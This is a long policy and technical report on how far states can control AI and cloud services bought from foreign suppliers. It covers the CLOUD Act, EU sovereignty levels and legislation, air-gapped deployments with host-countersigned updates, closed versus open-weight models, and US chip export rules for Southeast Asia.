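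The important word is control, because a company can control data that it doesn't hold. American courts generally find control where a company has a legal right to obtain the material, and some find it where the company has only the practical ability to get it. An American parent that can tell its German subsidiary to produce a file may therefore have to hand it over, even if the file has never left Germany. According to the German article *Cloud* (2026), legal scholars at the University of Cologne similarly concluded, in an opinion for Germany's interior ministry, that the Act covers data in EU data centres.

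Under the Act, American investigators normally need a judge's warrant to obtain the contents of someone's files or messages from European servers, and they must show probable cause that these contain evidence of a crime. A provider can challenge an order, but the Act's procedure for conflicts with foreign law helps only where the other country has a special agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have one, and the EU has been negotiating one for years. EU data protection law generally doesn't accept a foreign court order as sufficient grounds for sending personal data abroad, so a provider can be forced to break one system's law to obey the other's.

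In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. He added that Microsoft contests requests it considers unfounded and must comply with valid ones. His answer confirms that the data is legally exposed to American requests, but it isn't evidence that American officials have read French government data, and the claim that they haven't is Microsoft's own.

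Other American providers are in the same position. *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (Anthony, 2026) reports that analysts at theCUBE Research graded seven of the largest cloud companies on 40 sovereignty products and found that none had a solution to the CLOUD Act. The analysts work for the same company as the news site that published the article, so the coverage isn't independent, but the finding agrees with what Carniaux told the Senate.

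A European-owned provider has no American parent, but it can still face foreign legal claims. In 2025 a Canadian court upheld an order for OVHcloud to give customer data stored in Europe to police, despite the company's objection that French law forbade it. The court had jurisdiction because OVHcloud does business in Canada. The company is nevertheless part of a group that reached SEAL-3, a level at which non-EU law is not supposed to apply. The Commission's evaluators must have accepted incomplete insulation from foreign law, at least for companies with foreign branches.

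### What encryption can protect

Customers of American providers can also protect themselves by keeping their own encryption keys. If a provider stores only encrypted files and only the customer has the key, a court can order the provider to hand over the files, but they will be unreadable. The CLOUD Act does not itself require providers to be able to decrypt data.

Encryption with a customer-held key works well for storage and much less well for AI. The machine must decrypt a prompt before a model can answer it, because the model multiplies numbers that represent the prompt's words by its weights. While the model runs, the prompt, any attached documents, the intermediate results and the answer are all readable in the machine's memory. Before each job, the service sends the customer's key system a request to unlock the data. If the customer refuses, the model can't do the work. If the customer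 agrees, whoever administers the machine could copy its memory during processing, or alter the software so that it saves every prompt.

An American investigator might not be able to use this opening. The CLOUD Act covers data the provider already has, and the provider has little to hand over if a prompt stays in memory for only a second. Whether the supplier keeps logs matters more in practice. Anthropic's retention of Fable 5 data, for example, would have left it holding prompts for 30 days.

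With confidential computing, recent processors and AI chips can keep data in a sealed area of memory that the cloud operator's software cannot read. Before sending anything, the customer checks an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the hardware and the software it is running. The customer then has to trust the chip maker instead of the cloud operator, and for advanced AI chips the maker is usually American. Researchers with physical access to the machine have also extracted secrets from such sealed areas. Computing on data that stays encrypted throughout is possible, but still far too slow for large models.

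Even perfect encryption would leave some things exposed. The provider still sees which customer used the service, when and how heavily.

### An American subsidiary or a European operator

Suppliers mostly offer two corporate designs: an American-owned subsidiary, such as AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, and a European company running American software, such as S3NS. S3NS also has to follow France's SecNumCloud rules.

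SecNumCloud is a security qualification that ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, awards to cloud services. Since 2022 it has included protections against foreign law. The provider's head office must be in the EU. A single non-EU shareholder may hold at most 24 per cent of the company, and non-EU shareholders together may hold at most 39 per cent. Non-EU suppliers must be technically unable to obtain customers' data. S3NS, in which Google has a minority stake, qualified in December 2025.

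The two designs differ most in how useful it would be for an American court to order the American company to hand over customer data. AWS can build its European service so that employees in Seattle have no access to customer data, which makes such an order harder to carry out. But the American parent owns the European subsidiary and can replace its managers, which looks a lot like control under the CLOUD Act. A court could also order Google to produce S3NS customers' files, but if S3NS follows the SecNumCloud rules, Google doesn't have the files and can't demand them from S3NS.

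The same goes for disabling the service. The American government could order AWS to suspend its European cloud, but Google has no authority to suspend S3NS's cloud. If the American government forbade Google to work with S3NS, the company could keep running its current version but would stop receiving updates. New security flaws would go unrepaired, and the platform would become dangerous to use within months, perhaps sooner.

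The European operator's advantage is smaller for rule changes. S3NS can examine an update before installing it, which no AWS customer can do. But Google decides what the update contains, and the platform has far more code than a few engineers could check for a hidden function. AWS's design also has a practical advantage, because the company that wrote the software is there to repair it.

S3NS's ownership is European enough for the strict French rules, but its grade is SEAL-2, and the Commission's guidance describes a SEAL-2 provider as autonomous in its organisation "but not in its technical choices". The guidance also accepts "isolation by creating separate entities" as sufficient legal protection at SEAL-2, so the AWS design might qualify for the same level. If it did, two providers with very different exposure to American orders would have the same grade.

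Stanford's July 2026 survey of commercial offers suggests that partial solutions like these are the norm. Meinhardt and colleagues looked at what NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI sell as sovereign AI, and at products from smaller firms around the world. They found that the big companies' products give customers more control over infrastructure, data and running models locally, but often change how customers depend on the supplier without ending that dependence. Few of the smaller firms take "sovereign" to mean fully domestic, and most build on foreign technology.

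Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that governments should treat sovereignty as a means of widening their choices, for example through open-source AI, and should avoid losing access to the most advanced systems. This advice is sensible for most of what a government does, but it is less helpful for the few services that a state could not do without for even a day, because several foreign suppliers bound by the same law can all stop service at the same time.

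### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The SEAL levels bind only bidders for contracts that use them. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would give the whole EU a common set of levels and oblige member states to assess which public services need which level of protection. According to the proposal, three non-EU companies hold over 70 per cent of the European cloud market, while the share of EU providers fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has stayed there.

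The bill has four "Union assurance levels", which do not match the SEAL levels with the same numbers. The criteria below come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), and the shares of government data that the Commission expects at levels 1 to 3 come from the article *Cloud*.

| Level | Main criteria | Expected share of government data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider established in the EU, with its infrastructure and data there | 70% |
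| 2 | Proven measures against foreign access, disruption and degraded quality | 20% |
| 3 | No foreign control of the provider, with exceptions for approved countries; staff are EU citizens | 9% |
| 4 | No foreign control of the provider or of the software's development | The remaining 1% |

Level 2 is much closer to host control than anything in the SEAL definitions. A foreign-owned provider must show that it has prevented outsiders from reading customer data, interrupting the service or degrading its quality. It must also show that its owner cannot make it comply with another country's sanctions, embargoes or equivalent measures unless European law recognises them. An order like the one Anthropic received in June would probably count as such a measure. For foreign software, the provider must block any remote features that could disrupt the system, have the security-relevant parts of the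 source code audited, and keep a plan for switching to an alternative.

It is unclear whether an American company could prove all this. American providers can legally meet level 1, which requires little more than a European company with European data centres, although Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) says they cannot meet any of the levels. Lawyers are less certain about the higher levels. Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* suggests that the separate European structures of American suppliers could reach level 2 and possibly level 3. It also quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying that the CLOUD Act makes the stricter requirements "difficult to reach". AWS and Microsoft may pass level 2 if auditors accept reasonable precautions, but a supplier with an American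 parent will struggle if auditors take the word "prevented" literally.

A larger gap in the bill is that its criteria cover software but exclude hardware, so a service could reach level 4 on American chips. Firmware is code, so an auditor could arguably treat it as software and demand controls on it, but the annex is unclear on this. A remote function built into the chip itself would fall outside the criteria.

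Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council must both approve the bill. Parliament's two lead negotiators presented a draft report on 11 November 2026, which is not yet Parliament's position. According to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), the negotiators fear that providers will seek out the country with the most lenient assessment, and they want accredited auditors to apply common EU standards. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that opposition comes mostly from companies and groups outside the EU that consider the bill discriminatory. Mondaq gives late 2027 as the target for final adoption.

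## A disconnected national AI service: how one is built and run

Google and Microsoft both sell disconnected services, which run without a live network link to the supplier. Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped is a useful example because Google documents it in detail. It consists of server racks that run Google's cloud software inside the customer's data centre. A Google datasheet describes it as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* names three Singapore government bodies among the early users of Google's Gemini models on its on-site platform.

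Microsoft's counterpart is the disconnected version of Azure Local, its system for running cloud services on a customer's premises. The ordinary version must connect to Microsoft at least once every 30 days, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025). Customers who want the disconnected version must justify their need to Microsoft and accept fewer services (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). According to an opinion article in Computer Weekly, its component for running modern packaged applications fails when the system is fully cut off.

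A state that buys Google's racks has host control only if it also runs them itself, adds its own approval step for updates and chooses its AI model with care.

Google's name also appears on three related products, which work differently:

- Google Distributed Cloud connected runs on the customer's premises but keeps a link to Google.
- The air-gapped appliance is a portable machine of about 45 kilograms for places such as tents. Its public update instructions show how Google signs its software.
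- The American company Cirrascale sells a single Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs that runs Gemini and can work without any connection.

### Delivery and inspection

Before delivery, Google surveys the site for space, power, cooling and connectivity, then draws up a design. A hardware company ships the racks fully assembled. Google's *Zero Trust Strategy* (2025) says the company also vets the hardware's security, including its platform certificates and secure boot. A platform certificate is a signed record of the parts in a machine when it left the factory. Secure boot lets a machine start only software with a signature it trusts.

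The host's inspectors can compare the parts with these records, open a sample of the machines and look for equipment that nobody ordered. A hidden radio or mobile modem would allow remote access even in a building with no internet cable. The inspectors should also disconnect any remote maintenance link to the cooling and backup-power equipment. These inspections can find a swapped or added part, but probably not a function that the designer built into a chip.

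The software travels separately. Someone downloads it from Google, copies it to a portable drive and carries it into the isolated site. Staff there calculate a checksum, a short number derived from the whole file, and compare it with the one Google supplied. They can use either SHA256 or MD5 under Google's documentation, but the host should use SHA256 because researchers can construct two different files with the same MD5 checksum. Even with SHA256, an attacker who could replace both the file and the supplied checksum would pass the check.

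### Control plane, accounts and keys

The control plane runs on the racks, so scheduling, permissions and updates don't depend on a computer abroad. Users log in through the customer's existing identity system. For a disconnected service, the host needs one inside the isolated network, since the racks can't reach a cloud directory.

Google divides the work among three roles. The application operator builds and runs programs. The platform administrator manages permissions and is the only administrator who can grant access to customer data. Both work for the customer. The infrastructure operator runs the underlying system and has the highest level of access to it. This operator can be Google, a company the customer trusts or the customer itself.

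Whether the host has control depends largely on who operates the infrastructure. If Google's employees run the racks, Google can stop the service with a phone call, and the American government could order it to do so. A state that wants host control should use its own staff, or a local company that the supplier state can't easily pressure.

Google's design also limits what one operator can do alone. When an emergency repair needs special access, more than one person must approve it and a second person must take part. The access is temporary, the system records what the operators did, and they reset the account afterwards. The software also reverses system changes made outside the approved configuration files. These rules protect the host from a single corrupt employee, though not from several who work together.

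Google encrypts customer data in at least two layers. The keys trace back to hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it. The host has to hold the administrator credentials for these modules and keep its own backups. Nobody can confirm from public documents exactly how this works, because Google restricts its page on controlling the modules' keys to approved operating partners. A buyer should ask to see the page before signing. If the host loses both its local keys and the backups, Google can't recover the data.

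### Loading the model

Gemini became generally available on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). However, Google's *Available Generative AI models* lists only two models for that version, and both turn text into numbers for uses such as search and cannot write answers. The list may be out of date, but a host should still have the contract name the exact models it will receive.

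An open-weight model is simple to load. The host downloads the weights, checks them, carries them into the disconnected site and copies them to GPU memory. It can keep more copies elsewhere.

The supplier of a closed model must put the weights in the host country while hiding them from the host. Dave Driggers, Cirrascale's chief executive, explained one method in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The model is stored only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, and confidential computing stops the customer from reading it. If someone tampers with this protection, the server shuts down and records a marker, and must then go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

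This design creates two problems for a host state. First, the model has to be loaded again after a power cut. The host can do this alone if an encrypted copy and its key stay on site. If the supplier has to provide either of them, the service stays down until the supplier agrees to help. Driggers did not say which applies. Second, inspectors who probe the server for hidden functions may trigger the shutdown. Driggers was describing a product he was about to sell, and Google's own racks may work differently.

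The connected version of Google's platform cannot meet the description of host control. According to Google, Gemini on that version needs a constant internet connection for attestation, so anyone who can break the connection can presumably stop the model.

### Removing checks that call home

Disconnecting a system doesn't remove every form of outside control, because software may stop or slow down when it can't reach an outside server. Examples include Azure Local's 30-day rule and NVIDIA's licensing system, which slows a virtual machine after 20 minutes. Certificates can have the same effect without any connection, because machines reject them once they expire.

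The host shouldn't remove these checks itself, because the altered files would fail the signature check and the change would probably breach the contract. It can instead ask the supplier for a version without them, run a licence server on site, or choose a configuration that doesn't need one.

The host can then test the service before relying on it. Engineers install it on an isolated test system and record every attempt it makes to contact an outside address. They leave it running for longer than the longest grace period in the contract. They also move its clock forward by a year, and then by five, to find licences and certificates that will expire. Google's documentation includes instructions for reissuing some certificates locally, so the host can fix at least some of these expiries itself.

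Suppliers also want usage reports for billing. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* advertises a flat licence per server for Gemini, with no usage limits or tracking. If the contract matches the advertisement, the supplier has no commercial reason to ask for usage data.

### An update procedure with two signatures

Google's *Update and patch device* describes how to update its portable appliance. An operator downloads the package on a connected computer, checks Google's signature, copies the files to a USB drive and carries them into the isolated network. The operator checks the signature again there before unpacking anything. A single command then updates the control software, services, operating systems, network switch and storage, including firmware.

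Those steps require only Google's signature. For host control, the machines should also demand one from the host, so that neither side can change the service alone. The full procedure would run as follows:

1. The supplier builds the package and signs it. It includes a version number and a list of the software components, which Google already provides in a machine-readable form.
2. The host checks the signature at a receiving station outside the isolated network and scans the files. It then sends them in on a new drive or through a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. A drive that has been inside never goes back out.
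3. The host installs the package on a separate test system with the same hardware and no real data. Testers repeat the clock and connection tests, measure speed, and give the model a fixed set of prompts to see whether its answers or refusals have changed.
4. At least two officials approve the result. They countersign the exact file that the testers examined, with a key that never leaves the host's security module.
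5. Each machine checks both signatures and the version number. It rejects the package if either signature is missing or if the version is older than the one it runs.
6. The host updates a few machines first and keeps the old version available under a separate, equally strict procedure for going back.

The procedure has to cover every kind of rule change, including new weights, safety filters and access policies.

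| Check | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's signature | Someone with the supplier's key signed this exact file | That the file is harmless, or that nobody stole the key |
| Host's signature | Someone with the host's key approved this exact file | That the testers found every fault or hidden function |
| Both signatures, checked by the machine | Holders of both keys approved the file and nobody changed it afterwards | That the machine's own checking software is sound |

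The supplier's signature does not protect the host if harmful code was added before signing. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders put malicious code into the company's software before it signed the update, so customers' signature checks passed. A government could also order a supplier to add such code. The host's tests might catch a crude function that activates on a set date, but probably not one triggered by a rare combination of words in a prompt.

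The host also needs a rule that demands both signatures, because systems that trust several keys commonly accept a signature from any one of them. Google's *Rotate package validation certificate* explains how an operator can replace the appliance's root certificate, which determines whose packages the system accepts. A host might use this procedure to install its own certificate, but if that simply replaced Google's, the machines would still check only one signature. An insider with permission to change the certificate could also make the machines accept a stranger's packages, so changing it should require two people as well.

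The procedure is harder to apply to chip firmware because advanced chips check only for their maker's signature. The host can make the software that delivers firmware check for its own signature as well, but someone who bypasses that software can still install anything the maker has signed.

The supplier's terms may be a bigger obstacle than the engineering. Under Google's *Software support and deprecation policy*, operators must install each new minor version within 60 days, and within 120 at the latest unless Google directs otherwise. They may skip patches but not minor versions, so a host that rejects one minor version can't install any later one unless it or Google changes position. Google supports each version for a year after release, regardless of when the customer installs it, so a host that spends the full 120 days testing gets about eight months of support.

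Similarly, Google markets a fully managed Gemini service on customers' premises with "zero-touch" updates. Many businesses would like that, but a state that wants to approve each rule change needs a contract that lets it test the change first, refuse it, and ask for a corrected version.

### Logs and support requests

The racks record all privileged access and all requests between programs. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes a gateway that also logs every call to an AI model. A full log can contain secret documents that users pasted into prompts, so the host has to protect it as carefully as the documents. People who don't run the service should control the logs, and the storage should prevent anyone from altering old entries. Otherwise an operator who misused the system could erase the evidence.

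Someone also has to read them. When Google runs the system, Google's security centre monitors it around the clock. A host that becomes the operator takes on this work too.

Repairs can let sensitive data out. When the service develops a fault that local staff can't fix, the supplier's engineers will ask for diagnostic files, which may contain prompts, user names or details of the network. The host therefore needs an export procedure in which a second person examines each file and removes anything sensitive. The host should also refuse requests for a temporary remote connection, however urgent the repair.

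### How long the service runs without outside help

The estimates below assume that deliveries and help from abroad stop on the same day. The estimates for patches and support follow from Google's terms. The others are judgements based on how the parts work, and a particular installation could do better or worse.

| What stops | How long the service continues | What ends or weakens it |
|---|---|---|
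| Google's staff, if they run it | Hours to weeks | The first fault that needs top-level access |
| Renewal of a closed model's licence | Until expiry, or possibly the next power cut | The host can't reload the model |
| Security patches | Years, but with serious risk after two to four months | Attackers learn of flaws that the host can't repair |
| Support for the software version | Up to a year with support, then without it | Google stops fixing that version |
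| New drivers | Years on the same chips and models | A new model or chip needs a newer driver |
| New firmware | Years | A serious flaw or an expired certificate |
| Spare parts | Years, at falling capacity | Failed chips go unreplaced |

An isolated service can go longer without patches than one on the internet, because outsiders can't reach its flaws directly. But an attack could still arrive on any drive used to bring in documents. Google notes that some groups have been able to compromise air-gapped networks since 2005, and it also warns of insiders and tampered hardware.

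Drivers, the programs that let an operating system use a chip, are a less urgent problem. An old driver keeps working with old software. The main drawback is that the host can't move to some newer models, which need features that only a later driver supports.

Firmware is a problem even while supplies continue. Chip makers publish little of their firmware's source code, so the host can check that a firmware file matches the maker's signed version but can't tell everything the firmware does. Refusing all firmware updates would keep out new functions, but any function already present would stay. The host has to trust the maker or use the chips only for work where it can accept the risk.

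The effect of missing spare parts depends on how many chips fail and on whether technicians can rearrange the survivors. Suppose a service has 1,000 chips in 125 servers, and 5 per cent of the chips fail each year. The failure rate is invented, since it varies with heat, load and age. After t years without replacements, the share still working is

0.95^t, or about 77 per cent after five years.

A large model may need all eight chips in a server. If each chip has a 95 per cent chance of surviving the first year, the chance that all eight survive is 0.95^8, or about 66 per cent. If nobody can move chips between servers, only about 83 of the 125 servers will remain complete. Technicians could raise that to 118 by combining working chips. Trained repair staff would therefore save more capacity in the first year than a fairly large stock of spares.

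Staffing is expensive for a small service. Keeping two people on duty at all times takes 336 working hours a week, which is more than eight full-time jobs before holidays and sickness. The host also needs people to test updates, maintain the models and investigate attacks. A state that lacks such people can hire foreign contractors, but they might leave if their own government told them to.

### A closed model or an open-weight model on site

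| | Closed model on site | Open-weight model on site |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The host has the machine, but the supplier seals the weights inside it | The host has them as ordinary files |
| Who can alter the model | The supplier | The host, within the licence |
| Who can end its use | The supplier, by not renewing the licence or by refusing to reload the model | Nobody can remotely remove the host's copy |
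| What the contract allows | Use on approved machines for a fee | What the developer's licence permits |

VentureBeat reports that Cirrascale sells Gemini by the user, by the amount of text processed or at a flat price per server. Customers can own the server, but they buy only the right to get answers from the model, not any right to its weights.

Licences for open-weight models vary. The widely used Apache 2.0 licence allows people to use, change and redistribute a model, and its copyright permission is perpetual and irrevocable. Some developers write their own terms, which restrict who may use a model or for what. The model would still work if a government broke these terms, but the developer could sue, which matters to a government that expects others to respect its contracts.

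A closed model can still satisfy the definition of host control if its weights stay usable on site without the supplier's help, its licence does not expire, and the machines reject any version the host hasn't approved. The host could then block any change to the model but could make few changes itself. For example, if the model would not analyse malicious code, a defence ministry could add instructions or filters around it but couldn't retrain it. The ministry could retrain an open-weight model itself.

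Open weights let the host alter a model, but they also let anyone who has them, including a thief who copies the files, remove its safeguards. Open-weight models also lag behind the best closed ones. The host still has to test an open-weight model, because nobody can yet reliably predict how a model will behave by examining its billions of weights.

Many hosts would probably do best to use a closed model for demanding work and keep an open-weight model loaded, tested and ready on the same kind of hardware. Sambi says that Google's platform supports both Gemini and open models, and that its gateway can route requests among them. If the supplier stopped renewing the closed model, answers might get worse but the service would continue. This only works if ministries have already tested their applications with the open model, since a program built around one model's behavior may fail with another.

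### What disconnection costs

Patches arrive late, and part of the delay occurs before the host receives them. On 10 June 2024, Google (2024) released an air-gapped version with an operating system image dated 15 May, 26 days earlier. The version it released that October had an image 43 days old. If the host then tested the October version for a month, its machines would get some security fixes more than ten weeks after the image date. Google may have become faster since then, but the host's testing would still add to any remaining delay. The host can run fewer tests on urgent patches to install them sooner, but this increases the chance of approving something harmful.

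The machines also spend more time idle. A public cloud shares its chips among customers whose busy hours differ, while a national service has to own enough for its own busiest hour. A government that needs 400 chips at its peak but only 100 on average uses a quarter of its capacity, so each answer costs about four times what it would if the chips were always busy. Running long jobs at night helps, and Driggers expects AI agents to use some of the spare capacity. The test system, spare parts and local control plane add to the cost. Directions on Microsoft says that hosting the control plane for Microsoft's product significantly increases the hardware a customer needs.

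New models also take longer to arrive. Cirrascale's server needs a private connection to Google to load a new Gemini version. Customers who can't allow that connection have to wait for a replacement server with the new model already installed. After delivery, the host has to test and approve the model. A host that takes six months to do this will often be running a model that the supplier has already replaced elsewhere.

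Finally, the supplier can't monitor a disconnected service for misuse. A company that runs a model online can notice the same suspicious pattern in many customers' accounts and close them. The host has the logs but sees only its own users, and its staff may not recognise the early signs of, for example, someone planning a cyberattack. A contract to share selected incident reports with the supplier would restore only part of that monitoring.

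## AI data centres supplied by the United States to Southeast Asia and the Gulf

In November 2026 the White House announced that American companies would supply AI computing to governments in Southeast Asia, and called two of the planned services "sovereign". Whether the host states will control these services depends on unpublished contracts and American export licences. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has been buying American AI computing for longer, and its experience shows what the US government asks for in return.

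### What the November deals promise

President Trump announced the deals around the time of a Manila summit of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Tulsa Today's *Historic Economic Deals In Asia* (2026) gives the White House's wording. "SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI.

- The Philippines and the United States agreed to partner on supplying the Philippine sovereign cloud with "trusted U.S. Super Intelligence technology" through the SI Exports Program. The Philippine defence department also committed to a $63 million modernisation of its own cloud with American suppliers.
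- In Malaysia, "a U.S. consortium will develop a sovereign SI cloud for the Malaysian government".
- In Brunei, the state-owned network company Unified National Networks "intends to award" a data-centre tender to the American company Vertiv. It would buy the nearly $1 billion build-out from American vendors.

The White House made no commitments about who may disable or throttle these services, read their data, or approve rule changes. The contract terms are unpublished, and some contracts probably don't exist yet. Stan (2026) points out in *‘Whoever wins SI wins’* that several of the technology deals are only intentions, negotiations or offers, and that the White House did not name the Malaysian consortium.

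Malaysia will determine the design, procurement and operating arrangements of its sovereign AI cloud, its communications regulator said in a statement reported in The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*. According to the regulator, the infrastructure and data will be in Malaysia, under Malaysian law, and will remain in the country's "possession, custody and control". American firms may take part if they meet Malaysia's procurement and security requirements and the two sides conclude the necessary agreements.

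The United States and Malaysia describe Malaysia's sovereign AI cloud differently. The White House said that an American consortium will develop the cloud, while the Malaysian regulator spoke of potential American participation in a Malaysian project. The funding supports Malaysia's description, since Malaysia budgeted 2 billion ringgit (about $486 million) before the Americans joined and Washington has offered $50 million, about a tenth of that. According to Morningstar's *U.S. Offers $50 Million to Support Malaysia's Sovereign AI Cloud Initiative* (2026), the United States also intends to provide technical assistance and training.

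The regulator's phrase closely resembles the CLOUD Act's test for which data an American provider must hand over, but a Malaysian press statement would not bind an American court. The Malaysian government has said that it wants the cloud to protect classified information and personal data from foreign laws, so its contract with an American operator would need detailed terms ruling out access by the operator.

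Malaysia's right to set the operating arrangements could cover all four control questions. Malaysia could reserve every rule change to its own officials and forbid remote administration. It could also hand the whole operation to the American consortium and still accurately claim to have set the arrangements.

The Brunei deal leaves even more undecided. Vertiv mainly makes power and cooling equipment, so the announcement covers the bottom layer of the service and doesn't establish who will provide the chips, the control plane or the models. Brunei should first ask Vertiv whether its engineers will maintain the cooling from abroad.

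Malaysia had at least one other option, the Chinese company Huawei. In September it was seriously considering Huawei hardware for what appears to be the same project, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Choosing Huawei would have removed the American supplier but not every American legal claim. BIS, the US export-control agency, warned in May 2025 that anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Malaysia would also have depended on the Chinese government's goodwill instead of the American government's.

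### The American AI Exports Program

The SI Exports Program continues the American AI Exports Program under a name that fits the administration's new vocabulary. President Trump ordered the original program in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October. It is meant to sell countries everything they need to run AI in a single "full-stack" package. Mondaq's *U.S. Launches "American AI Exports Program"* lists the five parts of a package: hardware with cloud and networking, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health care or farming.

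Consortia of companies propose packages to the Commerce Department. The Secretary of Commerce selects the winners after consulting other departments, including State and Energy. Selected packages get priority access to federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance, and American diplomats help find buyers. For a poorer host state, the financing may matter more than the technology, since Chinese competitors often offer state credit.

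Proposals to the American AI Exports Program must comply with American export law, according to Mondaq's *Promoting The Export Of The American AI Technology Stack (Trump EO Tracker)*. Suppliers also have to explain who will build, own and operate the data centres. When the Commerce Department sought industry advice on the programme in late 2025, it asked how to structure those entities, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. The department could have required host ownership, or a right for the buyer to keep running what it had bought. The conditions in the President's order concern suppliers' obligations to the US government, so a host state has to negotiate its own protection separately.

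One objection to full-stack packages is that they make a country dependent on several American suppliers at once. The chips, cloud software and models from one consortium are built to work together, so it is hard to replace any of them later. In February 2026 the White House partly addressed this by announcing that partner countries' own AI companies could join the packages. That would give the host some local engineers and perhaps a local model, but American law would still bind the chipmakers.

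The programme's other problem is that the US government can stop the exports it promotes. Dean Ball made this criticism after the June withdrawal, and the administration's next chip rule gave host states another reason to take it seriously.

### From country quotas to case-by-case licences

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country, with exceptions described in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Eighteen close allies could buy chips without a licence. BIS would normally refuse licences for China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Most other countries, including Malaysia, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, each had a quota equivalent to about 50,000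 NVIDIA H100 chips through 2027.

Small orders didn't count. BIS measures a chip's power in "total processing performance", or TPP, and a single buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the allowance was

26,900,000 / 15,800 ≈ 1,700 chips.

That would be enough for a modest national AI service, such as one for a country's ministries, but not for training a frontier model.

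The rule also let BIS approve data-centre operators in advance. American and allied companies could get a single approval to build almost anywhere if they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries. Companies from most other countries could get approval for particular places, up to a fixed scale. BIS designed these approvals to account for different parties, who may own the building, guard it, own the chips, secure the software and use the computing power. A host state has to distinguish the same roles to find out who controls a service.

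The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and BIS removed it in November 2026. This ended the country quotas, the advance approvals for data centres and the control on model weights, according to National Law Review. Companies therefore no longer face a general licence requirement for sending the weights of closed models abroad, but Commerce can still impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June.

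The rule that replaced it adds Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which exporters need an American licence to ship advanced chips. About 40 countries already had that status, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule does not add the Philippines or Brunei, though BIS can add more countries. BIS decides each application individually and considers how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American officials.

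Supplying chips to the five countries requires no licence if the recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, whereas a Malaysian ministry buying the same chips needs one. BIS wants to stop chips from reaching China and presumably trusts American firms more than local ones. But the exemption makes chips easiest to supply under the ownership arrangement that gives the host state the least control.

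Malaysia will face this problem with its sovereign cloud. The project may qualify for the exemption if the American consortium receives and runs the chips, but the supplier will probably need a licence if Malaysia takes possession of them, as its regulator promised. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect the wider industry to shift towards American customers and operators without links to China.

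The second extension applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or other listed countries. The duty extends to operators that had no part in importing the chips, and WilmerHale notes that data centres run by American companies are not exempt. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign.

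A service that serves only the host's own ministries would rarely trigger this control. The control becomes a burden when a host tries to recover its costs by renting out idle chips. The host must then identify each customer's ultimate owner and give its American suppliers enough information to satisfy BIS. Jacob Helberg, the US Undersecretary of State for Economic Affairs, explained the aim in The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. He said that knowing where a chip is "answers only half the question", because Washington also needs to know who can use it from abroad.

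### The President's remarks on building abroad

Two days after the White House announced the Southeast Asian deals, President Trump told reporters that he would not allow American companies to build data centres in other countries, because China would take them. He then seemed to relax the ban, saying companies could go ahead but would face a "tremendous tax", according to Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas*. AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reports that he gave no details of enforcement and said he hadn't yet told his officials about the plan. The White House's summary of the briefing included the ban but didn't explain how it would work, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026).

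A tax would need an act of Congress. Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* says it is doubtful that Trump could get one after the midterm elections, and that American firms build abroad partly because some governments require their data to stay within their borders. But an administration can discourage foreign projects without a tax by delaying chip licences, attaching new conditions to them, or withdrawing the exemption for American companies in the five countries.

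The remarks also conflict with the chip rule that BIS had released four days earlier. The rule steers Southeast Asian supply towards American operators, but the President proposed to penalise those operators for being there. A host state that accepted less control in exchange for easier supply could lose the easier supply as well. A state that owns its data centre and relies on the United States only for equipment might escape a penalty on American builders, but it would still need a licence if it is one of the listed countries.

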